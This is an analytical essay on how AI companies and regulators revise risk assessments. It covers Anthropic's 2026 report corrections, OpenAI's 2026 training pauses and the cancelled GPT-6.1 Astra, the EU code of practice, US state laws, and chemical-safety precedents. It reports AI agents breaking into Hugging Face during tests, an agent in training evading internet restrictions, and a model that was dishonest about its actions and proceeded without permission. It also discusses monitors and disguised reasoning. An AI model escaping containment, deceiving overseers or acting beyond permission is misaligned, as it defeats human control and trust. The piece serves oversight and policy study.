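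When a new document discloses a fault, people still relying on an older report about an affected model may not see it, so the older report needs a note too. The April update's changelog could not provide that note for the February report. The two changes METR expected in the section on automated research were about the survey.

### Changelogs and ratings

Anthropic often corrects its documents within days. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. The next day, the company removed a quotation that had come from a different model, Opus 4.6. It also corrected the card's account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, which did not match the latest version of the group's report.

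The 10 April changes to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) were more important. According to its changelog, staff clarified that they had tested only one key component of a monitoring system against deliberate attempts to defeat it, which is narrower evidence than the first version implied. The changelog lists no change to the overall rating.

Other corrections took longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 contained wrong figures for a coding test. Anthropic published the correct figures on 5 August 2025 in a document about the next model, but did not fix the original until 2 September. For four weeks, the two documents gave different figures.

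In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. It corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June 2026. Seven weeks later, in the August Risk Report, it raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

Because the ratings are words without numbers, some changes are hard to interpret. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low in the summary but "low for the time being" in the section itself. The post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)* describes the August rating as staying at low, with noticeably less conviction. People could conclude that the risk had risen or that it had not changed, depending on which February rating they use. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) gives more useful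 details from Anthropic, which reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged and that its research was significantly faster with AI, but probably not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic also changed the threshold for automated research in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. Still, anyone comparing February's conclusion with August's has to check whether the models, the evidence or the test changed.

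### The filters that were not running

The most serious late fact in the August report concerned Anthropic's classifiers, programs that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. In February Anthropic had listed the classifiers, and manual vetting of anyone exempt from them, among its protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on contractors' 133 million conversations with the models.

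Anthropic therefore gave the February rating of "very low but not negligible" about nine months into a gap it had not noticed. In August it raised the risk rating for the earlier period, though to no higher than low. The gap already existed in February, so the original rating was an error rather than a stale judgment. The error resembles the engineer's misreading of the water company's table, except that Anthropic controlled the system and could have checked it. The danger was probably smaller because contractors are a more limited group than the public.

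An outsider would have had little chance of finding this. METR could spot a miscounted survey answer because Anthropic gave it the details, but a written description of a filter doesn't show whether the filter is on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report, but according to thezvi, it had not done so for the August report.

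### Staleness or a working process

Anthropic's 2026 risk documents could be criticised for always lagging behind the evidence. The August report did not have to cover the company's newest model, METR found that part of the February report did not support its own conclusion, and a missing safeguard went unrecorded for months. In Anthropic's defence, people know about these problems mainly because the company published them. It also wrote a new analysis when Mythos Preview arrived, dated its corrections, let METR publish an unfavourable review and raised its own risk rating. British officials did nothing comparable with their assessment of Iraq's weapons in early 2003.

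The defence is convincing for new models and for mistakes in wording, where Anthropic usually acted within days. It is weaker for safeguards, partly because of the policy's deadlines. Anthropic has 30 days to publish if it determines that an internal model is significantly more dangerous than the ones it has analysed, but it can generally wait for the next report if a safeguard differs from its description in a Risk Report. The gap in the classifiers ended in April, and the public learned of it in August. A failed safeguard can raise the risk as much as a stronger model can, so the 30-day limit should apply to both.

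## OpenAI's release decisions from July to December 2026

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every few months, but OpenAI writes its main safety documents when it is about to release a model. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI learned some of the most important new facts between releases, during training and testing. It paused training twice, released GPT-6 Astra after rating it at the highest level of cyber risk, and cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's written rules specified when staff should review their safeguards, but staff had to improvise much of the response.

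### From test results to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of risk. In cyber, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

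Before a release, staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, uses this report to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well they work, and the risk that remains. The group reviews both reports and advises whether the model is safe to deploy, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

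OpenAI also made some provision for evidence that arrives after approval. If it finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it will check the information and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. If a risk develops rapidly, staff can ask the advisory group for an urgent review. They must also reassess a model if a significant change in how people can use it means the old reports no longer reasonably apply. These provisions depend on judgement, and none sets a deadline or requires OpenAI to withdraw the model during a review.

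In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European law. Under the framework, staff record why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could make that reasoning fail. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, the company must update its report if something materially undermines the reasoning, such as further training or a serious incident. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exemption saves work when the new model replaces the old one, but it is harder to justify if customers keep using the old one.

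### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. For about a week, the company relied on protections without knowing they had failed.

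According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company had recently had a milder warning when employees trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed. It paused their access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some of them use the model again.

The break-in undermined the assumption that a model under test would stay inside its test environment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had warned in April 2025 that a model able to get past its isolation and monitoring could stop the company from tracking every other risk. But at the High level, the framework required safeguards against a misbehaving model only for large-scale internal use, so OpenAI could test a model before then with only the general security controls in place.

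OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged on 18 August that the company had not monitored every run in which models used tools. It later said that retrospective tests suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI had safeguards that would have worked but had not applied them to its own tests, much as Anthropic had filters that did not run on its contractors' conversations.

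As soon as OpenAI knew, it stopped work in its research clusters where frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but did not give the dates. OpenAI published its explanation on 18 August, 29 days after the discovery. It mentioned no interruption to the models customers were already using.

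### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the evening of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

In this situation, the *Preparedness Framework* required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards and security standards the model would need. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

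OpenAI introduced stricter controls on Astra and paused only the activities that did not yet meet them. As of 18 August, it was still running smaller-scale training and evaluations, but many other workloads and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was indeed Critical.

OpenAI could argue that this complied with its rule, because on 7 August its model was only possibly Critical and it had already begun to specify tighter controls. But in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. A halt also means little if the company can write new requirements and continue any work that meets them the same day. The trigger did make OpenAI act within a day, but it left the company to decide the hardest question, how good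 the protections had to be, while it was waiting to resume training. OpenAI could have settled that standard under less pressure when it published the rule almost sixteen months earlier.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI announced at the same time that its safeguards were sufficient for release, but that it would at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cyber work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company declined to say when the general version would come out. According to AFP, the rollout began on 3 September, two days after the Critical rating, which had come 25 days after the first public warning.

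The evidence for the safeguards was encouraging but incomplete. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore depended on filters and account monitoring as well as the model's refusals.

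OpenAI had also built a test based on the July break-in. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This was good evidence about a failure OpenAI already knew about, but weaker evidence about failures it had not seen. The framework called for a measure of success and a pass mark for each safeguard. The 1 September announcement gave results without pass marks, although OpenAI promised more detail in Astra's system card.

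### The second pause and the cancelled release

On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a wider pause covering other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run under the August requirements, which included tighter isolation from the internet. It was therefore new evidence about the controls OpenAI had relied on to restart.

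A few days later OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes at length from a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why. Jain said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. It was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI told the newspaper that the training pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

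Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the cancellation a decision in the normal course of business. That seems fair, because OpenAI's 2025 framework had listed lying to users and trying to escape a container as evidence against a claim that a model follows instructions. Staff tested for similar behaviour, found it and held the model back before the public could use it, without waiting for an outside incident.

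The decision also showed how quickly evidence about one model can become a poor guide to the next. On 1 September OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, and less than four weeks later it judged Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, unfit for release. In the framework, OpenAI had suggested that most releases might need few new safeguards or tests of them. If it had relied mainly on Astra's results to assess the new model, it could have missed the decline. The company still hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the cancelled model's base, the version before reinforcement learning.

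By 23 October, OpenAI had ended the pause or was preparing to end it. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that day, has a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 18 August OpenAI promised to change the *Preparedness Framework* to cover safeguards in both training and deployment. It made its most specific proposal on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability, which makes safety harder to prove than in aviation or nuclear power. It was still working on a framework to turn these practices into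 rules.

Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would check their training data for tasks that reward cheating. They would prevent automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to disguise it. They would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further work. Monitors would automatically pause any run that triggered a serious enough alert. Developers would keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody could alter, to help investigators establish later what happened and when.

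The proposal would add a decision point during training. Without it, both the July and the September failures would fall between release reviews. This is an improvement, but the model keeps changing during training, which is not a problem at a release review. A safety case that is sound when a run starts may therefore be stale two weeks later, even if nobody changes the test environment. Developers would need to repeat the important tests during the run and decide beforehand which results would stop it. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of the model inside or outside the company.

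By 18 November OpenAI had extended staged approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before it went to outside customers. OpenAI had also decided that frontier training should have no live internet access. This was considerably stricter than its approach in August, when it was still adding controls on which workloads could reach the internet. The Safety Advisory Group's role in the reviews was less definite. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group, although the 2025 framework has the group review every covered release.

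### Which responses had a rule behind them

The table compares what OpenAI had written down beforehand with what it did.

| New fact | Rule written beforehand | OpenAI's response | Time from the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents under test had broken into Hugging Face | Review safeguards that may not be working | Paused risky research work, then some training for two weeks | Immediate after discovery |
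| Astra might be Critical | Halt development of a Critical model until standards exist | Paused only work below the new controls | 1 day |
| Astra was Critical | Have sufficient safeguards during development and before release | Released it with limits on cyber work | 2 days from announcement |
| An agent in training had reached an outside chatbot | Review safeguards that may not be working | Stopped the run, then paused other work on the most capable models | Up to 5 days for the wider pause |
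| GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests | Assess models before release | Cancelled the release | Before any public use |

OpenAI improvised most in the first and fourth cases. It paused when its rule required only a review, which counts in the company's favour. But it set the conditions for restarting only after it had stopped, when every further week was delaying its research. Outsiders therefore could not check the decision to restart against an earlier promise.

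OpenAI's new monitoring rules are more exact. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags worrying activity. If the system detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. But up to an hour could pass before the pause, which may be a long time for a fast agent. The rule also applies only to the run, not to any document that had judged the run safe.

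### Complaints about delay and cost

Thezvi welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra but thought that releases were too frequent. GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier, and he argued that the public could do without one version while OpenAI learned from the failure. He wrote that the safety-case guidelines might not be enough, though they would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully followed them. The sequence of events supports his concern, since OpenAI changed its training rules after agents had escaped from tests, and again after another agent found a gap.

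OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers (the computing used to run models rather than adjust their weights). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* called this overhead a "hidden operational tax". Over a year, it would equal the computing needed to run the same workloads for about ten more weeks, so permanent monitoring may use more resources than a two-week pause. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

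OpenAI's retrospective tests could also support an argument that much of this was unnecessary. If the product safeguards would have prevented the July break-in, the company could simply have switched them on during its tests. The September incident weakens that argument. By then OpenAI had extended its monitoring and strengthened its isolation, and an agent still reached the internet.

A developer that pauses also risks falling behind one that does not. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

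### The proposal for shared thresholds

According to the same article, published on 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide safety standards. Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass an agreed level of ability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

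OpenAI suggested setting the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a model gives the correct next word a probability p each time. Its perplexity is

e^(−average of ln p)

A model has a perplexity of 10 if it always gives the correct word a probability of 10%, and a perplexity of 5 if it always gives it 20%. Companies could agree, for example, to write a new safety case before any model's perplexity fell below 6. Staff would find that threshold clearer than asking whether a model is "significantly" more capable.

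But a model can become more dangerous without predicting text much better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. Perplexity might therefore barely reflect abilities that OpenAI adds through further reinforcement learning on GPT-6.1 Astra's base. OpenAI published its models' perplexity to encourage a common measure, but it calculated the figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

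## Rules for revising AI risk documents

OpenAI wrote its own rules for stopping and restarting work, and it can rewrite them. Public authorities have begun to set rules too. The most detailed are in a European code of practice from July 2025, under which a developer must update its risk report on a model when the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The code is strict about changes a developer makes deliberately but much looser about new evidence. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mostly require a new report with each new model and do not generally require a developer to correct its report on a model already in use.

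### The European code and its two documents

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that develop general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is optional, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance in other ways.

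A developer that signs the chapter promises to write two kinds of document. Its Framework describes how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. A Model Report applies this method to one model and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The developer must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model. The Model Report is therefore the main decision document, and Measure 7.6 of the code covers revisions to it.

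### Grounds for an update

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". This applies even if the model has not changed since release. An outdated product name does not trigger an update.

The European Commission's code gives five examples of such grounds. The table pairs each one with a similar event in another field.

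| Ground for an update | Similar event |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer named in advance has come true | The water pressure at the bus depot falls below a limit set by the engineer |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed or will change materially | Boeing gives MCAS about four times its earlier range of movement |
| People's use of the model, or the products built on it, have changed or will change materially | The RAF flies its Nimrods harder over Iraq and Afghanistan |
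| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | A hot-air duct fails on another Nimrod |
| Tests prove less valid, test methods improve materially, or the assessment otherwise looks materially inaccurate | SIS learns that its source has been lying |

The second and third grounds include future changes, so a developer that plans to add a tool cannot wait to see how people use it. The fourth ground also covers other companies' models if the developer would assume, from public or private information, that their abilities and tendencies are materially similar to those of its own model. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not.

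The fifth ground is the broadest. It covers cases where the model hasn't changed but researchers have found a better way to test it. It probably also covers errors, such as Anthropic's mistaken belief that its filters were running on contractors' conversations. If so, the developer has to update the report whether it went stale or was defective from the start, and nobody has to decide which first.

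### Conditions stated in advance

The first ground depends on Measure 7.2 of the code, under which a developer must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions in which its justification would no longer hold. The bus company's engineer left such a condition out of her report.

Developers write these conditions themselves, however, and the code does not require them to be measurable. "This argument would fail if the model became much better at evading oversight" and "this argument would fail if the model evaded its monitor in 15 of 100 weekly attempts" would both seem to comply, but a new member of staff would know when to act only if given the second. The code does require the risk tiers in a developer's Framework to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer could use the same measurements for its conditions.

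The developer must also leave a safety margin when it decides that a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for tests that missed some of its abilities, and for safeguards that people might get around. With a wider margin, a small surprise is less likely to undermine the justification, so the developer has to update it less often, but it must reject some models that it could otherwise have released.

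Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor their models after release, partly to find out whether a Model Report needs an update. Suggested methods include collecting users' complaints, paying people to find flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Developers must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment.

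### Two speeds of revision

The deadline for an update depends on what undermined the justification. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the reassessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. If the reason comes from elsewhere, such as an incident or a new test, the developer should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it.

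There are good reasons to set a looser deadline for revisions prompted by new evidence than for those prompted by a developer's own changes. A developer can postpone releasing a change, but it cannot postpone an incident at another company, and it would be unreasonable to demand a finished analysis on the day the news arrives. However, new evidence can reveal just as much danger as a new feature, and the looser deadline applies when people are already using the model.

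The code gives some indication of what might be reasonable. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer that needs new tests can hardly finish in less than a month. Deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter. A developer normally has five days to send the AI Office an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The office could therefore know about an incident for several weeks while the Model Report still describes the model as acceptably safe.

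There is also a routine update every six months, but only for models that are among a developer's most capable on the market. The developer can skip it in any of three circumstances:

1. The model's abilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report.
2. The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

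The first exception is reasonable if the main worry is that developers will quietly improve their models, but it removes the routine check for models that haven't changed. An unchanged model might become riskier because far more hospitals depend on it, or because attackers share a new way around its safeguards. The general test should catch such changes, but only if someone notices them. A scheduled deadline, like the five-year limit on programmatic environmental reviews, is most useful when nobody has.

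The third exception lets a developer rely on an earlier assessment of another model. The new model must have no materially different risk scenarios, score at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but one stale assessment can undermine several others. If new evidence shows that the reference model is not acceptably safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped.

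Each updated report must include a version number, the date and a changelog that explains how and why the developer changed it. The developer does not have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. It has five business days to send the update to the AI Office after "confirming" it, which means giving it the necessary internal approvals. The code sets no deadline for those approvals.

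### What happens to the model meanwhile

Measure 4.2 allows a developer to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the developer cannot make that determination, or can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, then before continuing it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again.

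The code is unclear about whether a determination still holds when new evidence has undermined its justification but the developer has not finished its new assessment. On a strict reading, the determination lapses with its justification, and the developer must restrict or withdraw the model until it makes a new determination. On a looser reading, the old determination stands until the developer replaces it. The strict reading fits better with the code's introduction, which says to interpret the code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. But a "reasonable" period for updates would matter much less if every update began with a withdrawal. A sensible developer would restrict only the features that the new evidence concerns.

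### An invented model under the code

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March 2027. In its Model Report, it accepts the risk of serious cyberattacks because the model can write attack code but cannot run code on machines connected to the internet. It adds that this argument would fail if the model could run code on such machines. In May the developer wants to release a tool that would let the model do this. The dates below allow 20 business days for testing each update, then a week for writing and approval, and ignore public holidays.

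| Date | Event | Position under the code |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Two weeks before release | The developer must have approved its Framework by now |
| 1 March | The developer releases the model | The AI Office must have the Model Report |
| 12 April | Staff begin testing the new tool | The developer must finish the update before releasing the tool |
| 14 May | Managers approve the first update | The developer has five business days to send it |
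| 17 May | The developer releases the tool | The release is permitted if the risks are acceptable |
| 21 May | | The AI Office must have the first update |
| 14 June | Another company's similar model uses such a tool to break into a bank | The developer has grounds for an update if this undermines its justification |
| 21 June | Staff finish comparing the models and begin new tests | The developer must consider restricting the tool |
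| 23 July | Managers approve the second update | The AI Office must have it by 30 July |
| 30 January 2028 | Six months after the second update | A routine update is due unless an exception applies |
| 1 March 2028 | One year after release | A review of the Framework is due |

Customers can use the tool on 17 May, but the AI Office may not receive the analysis until 21 May. The code requires the developer to analyse a change before releasing it, but doesn't give the AI Office a chance to object before the release. The gap can be longer, because a developer acting in good faith may send a report or update up to 15 business days late if it provides a shorter interim version without delay.

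The developer approves a new analysis 39 days after the break-in at the bank. Whether that delay is reasonable depends largely on what the developer does in the meantime. If it switches off the tool on 15 June, the original argument holds again and the developer can take as long as it needs to run the tests. If it leaves the tool on, even two weeks might be too long. The code does not make this distinction explicitly, but the AI Office could.

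In January the developer plans to release a more capable model on 21 February, so it skips the routine update. Then the new model fails its final tests and the developer cancels it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The code sets no new deadline for the update. The fairest reading is that the exception ends when the developer learns that the new model won't be released in time, but by then the update is late.

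### Reviewing the method as well as the report

An incident can show that the method behind a report is wrong, and updating the report on one model would leave the same mistake in all the others. Under Measure 1.3, a developer must review its Framework at least every 12 months after it releases a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework, or its own compliance with it, has been or will be materially undermined. These grounds include a material change in how it develops models, incidents suggesting that the risks are unacceptable, and safeguards that are becoming less effective.

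In the review, the developer asks whether its methods suit its present models and those it expects to develop or sell over the next 12 months. It also lists when it did not follow the Framework and why. This list is valuable because a developer can have a sound written method and still not follow it. OpenAI's July break-in, for example, happened partly because the company had not applied its product safeguards to its own tests.

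### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the important duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's law, sets out a pattern that the other two states largely adopted. A large developer publishes a framework for managing catastrophic risks, reviews it at least once a year and updates it "as appropriate". If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no deadline for making a change after the developer learns that the framework is inadequate, only for announcing one it has chosen to make.

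Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law does not separately require developers to revise the report when evidence changes. If the invented model were on sale in California, the break-in at the bank would not require its developer to revise the report. Even the new tool might not count as a substantial modification, because the developer decides what counts and describes its approach in its framework.

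California law requires a large developer to describe in its framework "any criteria that trigger updates" and to comply with that framework. A company that promised in its framework to review its report within 30 days of a serious incident would therefore be legally required to do so. But a company with no such criteria seems free to report that it has none, so the law puts the greatest burden on developers that make the most exact promises.

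The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. It is unclear whether leaving an old report online counts as making a statement. If it does not, a developer can leave up a report that was honest when it was released, unchanged, even after its conclusion no longer holds.

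California also expects large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risks from models they use internally. They send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. They may amend an incident report when they learn more but do not have to. Under the European Commission's code, by contrast, a developer updates its report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks.

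New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The section on frameworks and transparency reports, New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has almost the same update rules as California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped outside audits but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), a new state office can require more reporting, including information after an incident, so New York may still go further than California without another vote.

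Illinois' governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as the first state AI law to require independent audits of compliance. Large developers must publish frameworks and, from 1 January 2028, hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can read unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must describe any material departure from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Since developers must comply with their own frameworks, an auditor could check whether a developer followed its revision triggers.

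Lawyers disagree about when Illinois developers must start publishing transparency reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's general effective date and 2028 for its framework and audit duties. The clause on transparency reports has no later date, but Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists the reports under 2028.

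New York and Illinois both prohibit a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Illinois requires the developer to renew the statement every year and whenever the information materially changes, and can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file one. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires renewal every two years and after a material change. A stale risk report might deserve this kind of consequence, but the Illinois statement covers the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Under this rule, a company could lose its right to operate in Illinois over an out-of-date list of owners, but not over an out-of-date risk assessment.

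### Two older rules for chemical plants

Industrial regulators faced these problems decades earlier. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after staff bypassed a faulty reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. Engineers came to see such changes as hazards in themselves, because a repair can make a safely designed plant dangerous.

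The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's 1992 process-safety rule requires companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to document changes to their chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures before making them. The company must record the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The only exemption is for a replacement in kind, such as a new valve that meets the same specification as the old one. The company must also tell affected workers about the change and train them before the changed process starts up.

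This rule avoids the hardest part of a materiality test, which is judging how dangerous a change is before reviewing it. Staff first check whether the new part meets the same specification, which they can usually tell from a data sheet, and consider the danger only later, in the written review. At Boeing, engineers had to decide whether the stronger MCAS was more hazardous before anyone could insist on a fuller analysis. An AI developer could follow the same order as the rule by reviewing every change to a model's weights, tools, memory or safeguards, and keeping most of those reviews very short.

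The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 deals better with new knowledge. The operator of a high-hazard site must review its safety report at least every five years, after a major accident, and whenever new facts or technical knowledge justify it, including lessons from accidents and near misses elsewhere. The national authority can also ask for such a review, so the decision does not depend only on the operator's judgement. The operator must also review the report, update it if necessary and inform the authority before making a modification that could seriously affect the danger of a major accident.

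The authority must prohibit the use of a site if its safety measures are seriously deficient, and it may do so if the operator has not submitted a required report on time. The authority can therefore close a plant over a missing update before anyone proves it is dangerous.

| Rule and start date | Trigger | Owner | Deadline | Activity meanwhile | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code (duties under the AI Act apply from August 2025) | Justification materially undermined, or six months for the most capable models | Developer | Before releasing a deliberate change, otherwise a reasonable time | Changed version waits, and the developer decides whether to restrict the existing one | AI Office |
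| California SB 53 (January 2026) | New or substantially modified model, or yearly framework review | Developer | At release, or 30 days to publish a changed framework | Continues | The public |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | As in California | Developer | As in California | Continues if the disclosure statement is current | The public |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028) | As in California | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | As in California | Continues if the disclosure statement is current | The public, and state officials for the audit |
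| Seveso III (national rules from June 2015) | Five years, major accident, new facts or significant modification | Site operator, or the authority on request | Before a modification, with no fixed limit for new facts | Authority must stop use if safety measures are seriously deficient | National authority |
| US process-safety rule (1992) | Any change except a replacement in kind | Employer | Before the change | Change waits and the rest of the plant continues | Affected workers |

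All six rely mainly on the company to start a revision, and none sets a number of days for reassessing the risk after new evidence. The largest difference is in what an authority can do when the company is slow. The chemical rules also cover something easier to keep under review. A plant may run for forty years, so a review every five years gives it about eight reviews. A model on the market for 18 months would get two or three under the six-month rule, unless an exception applies.

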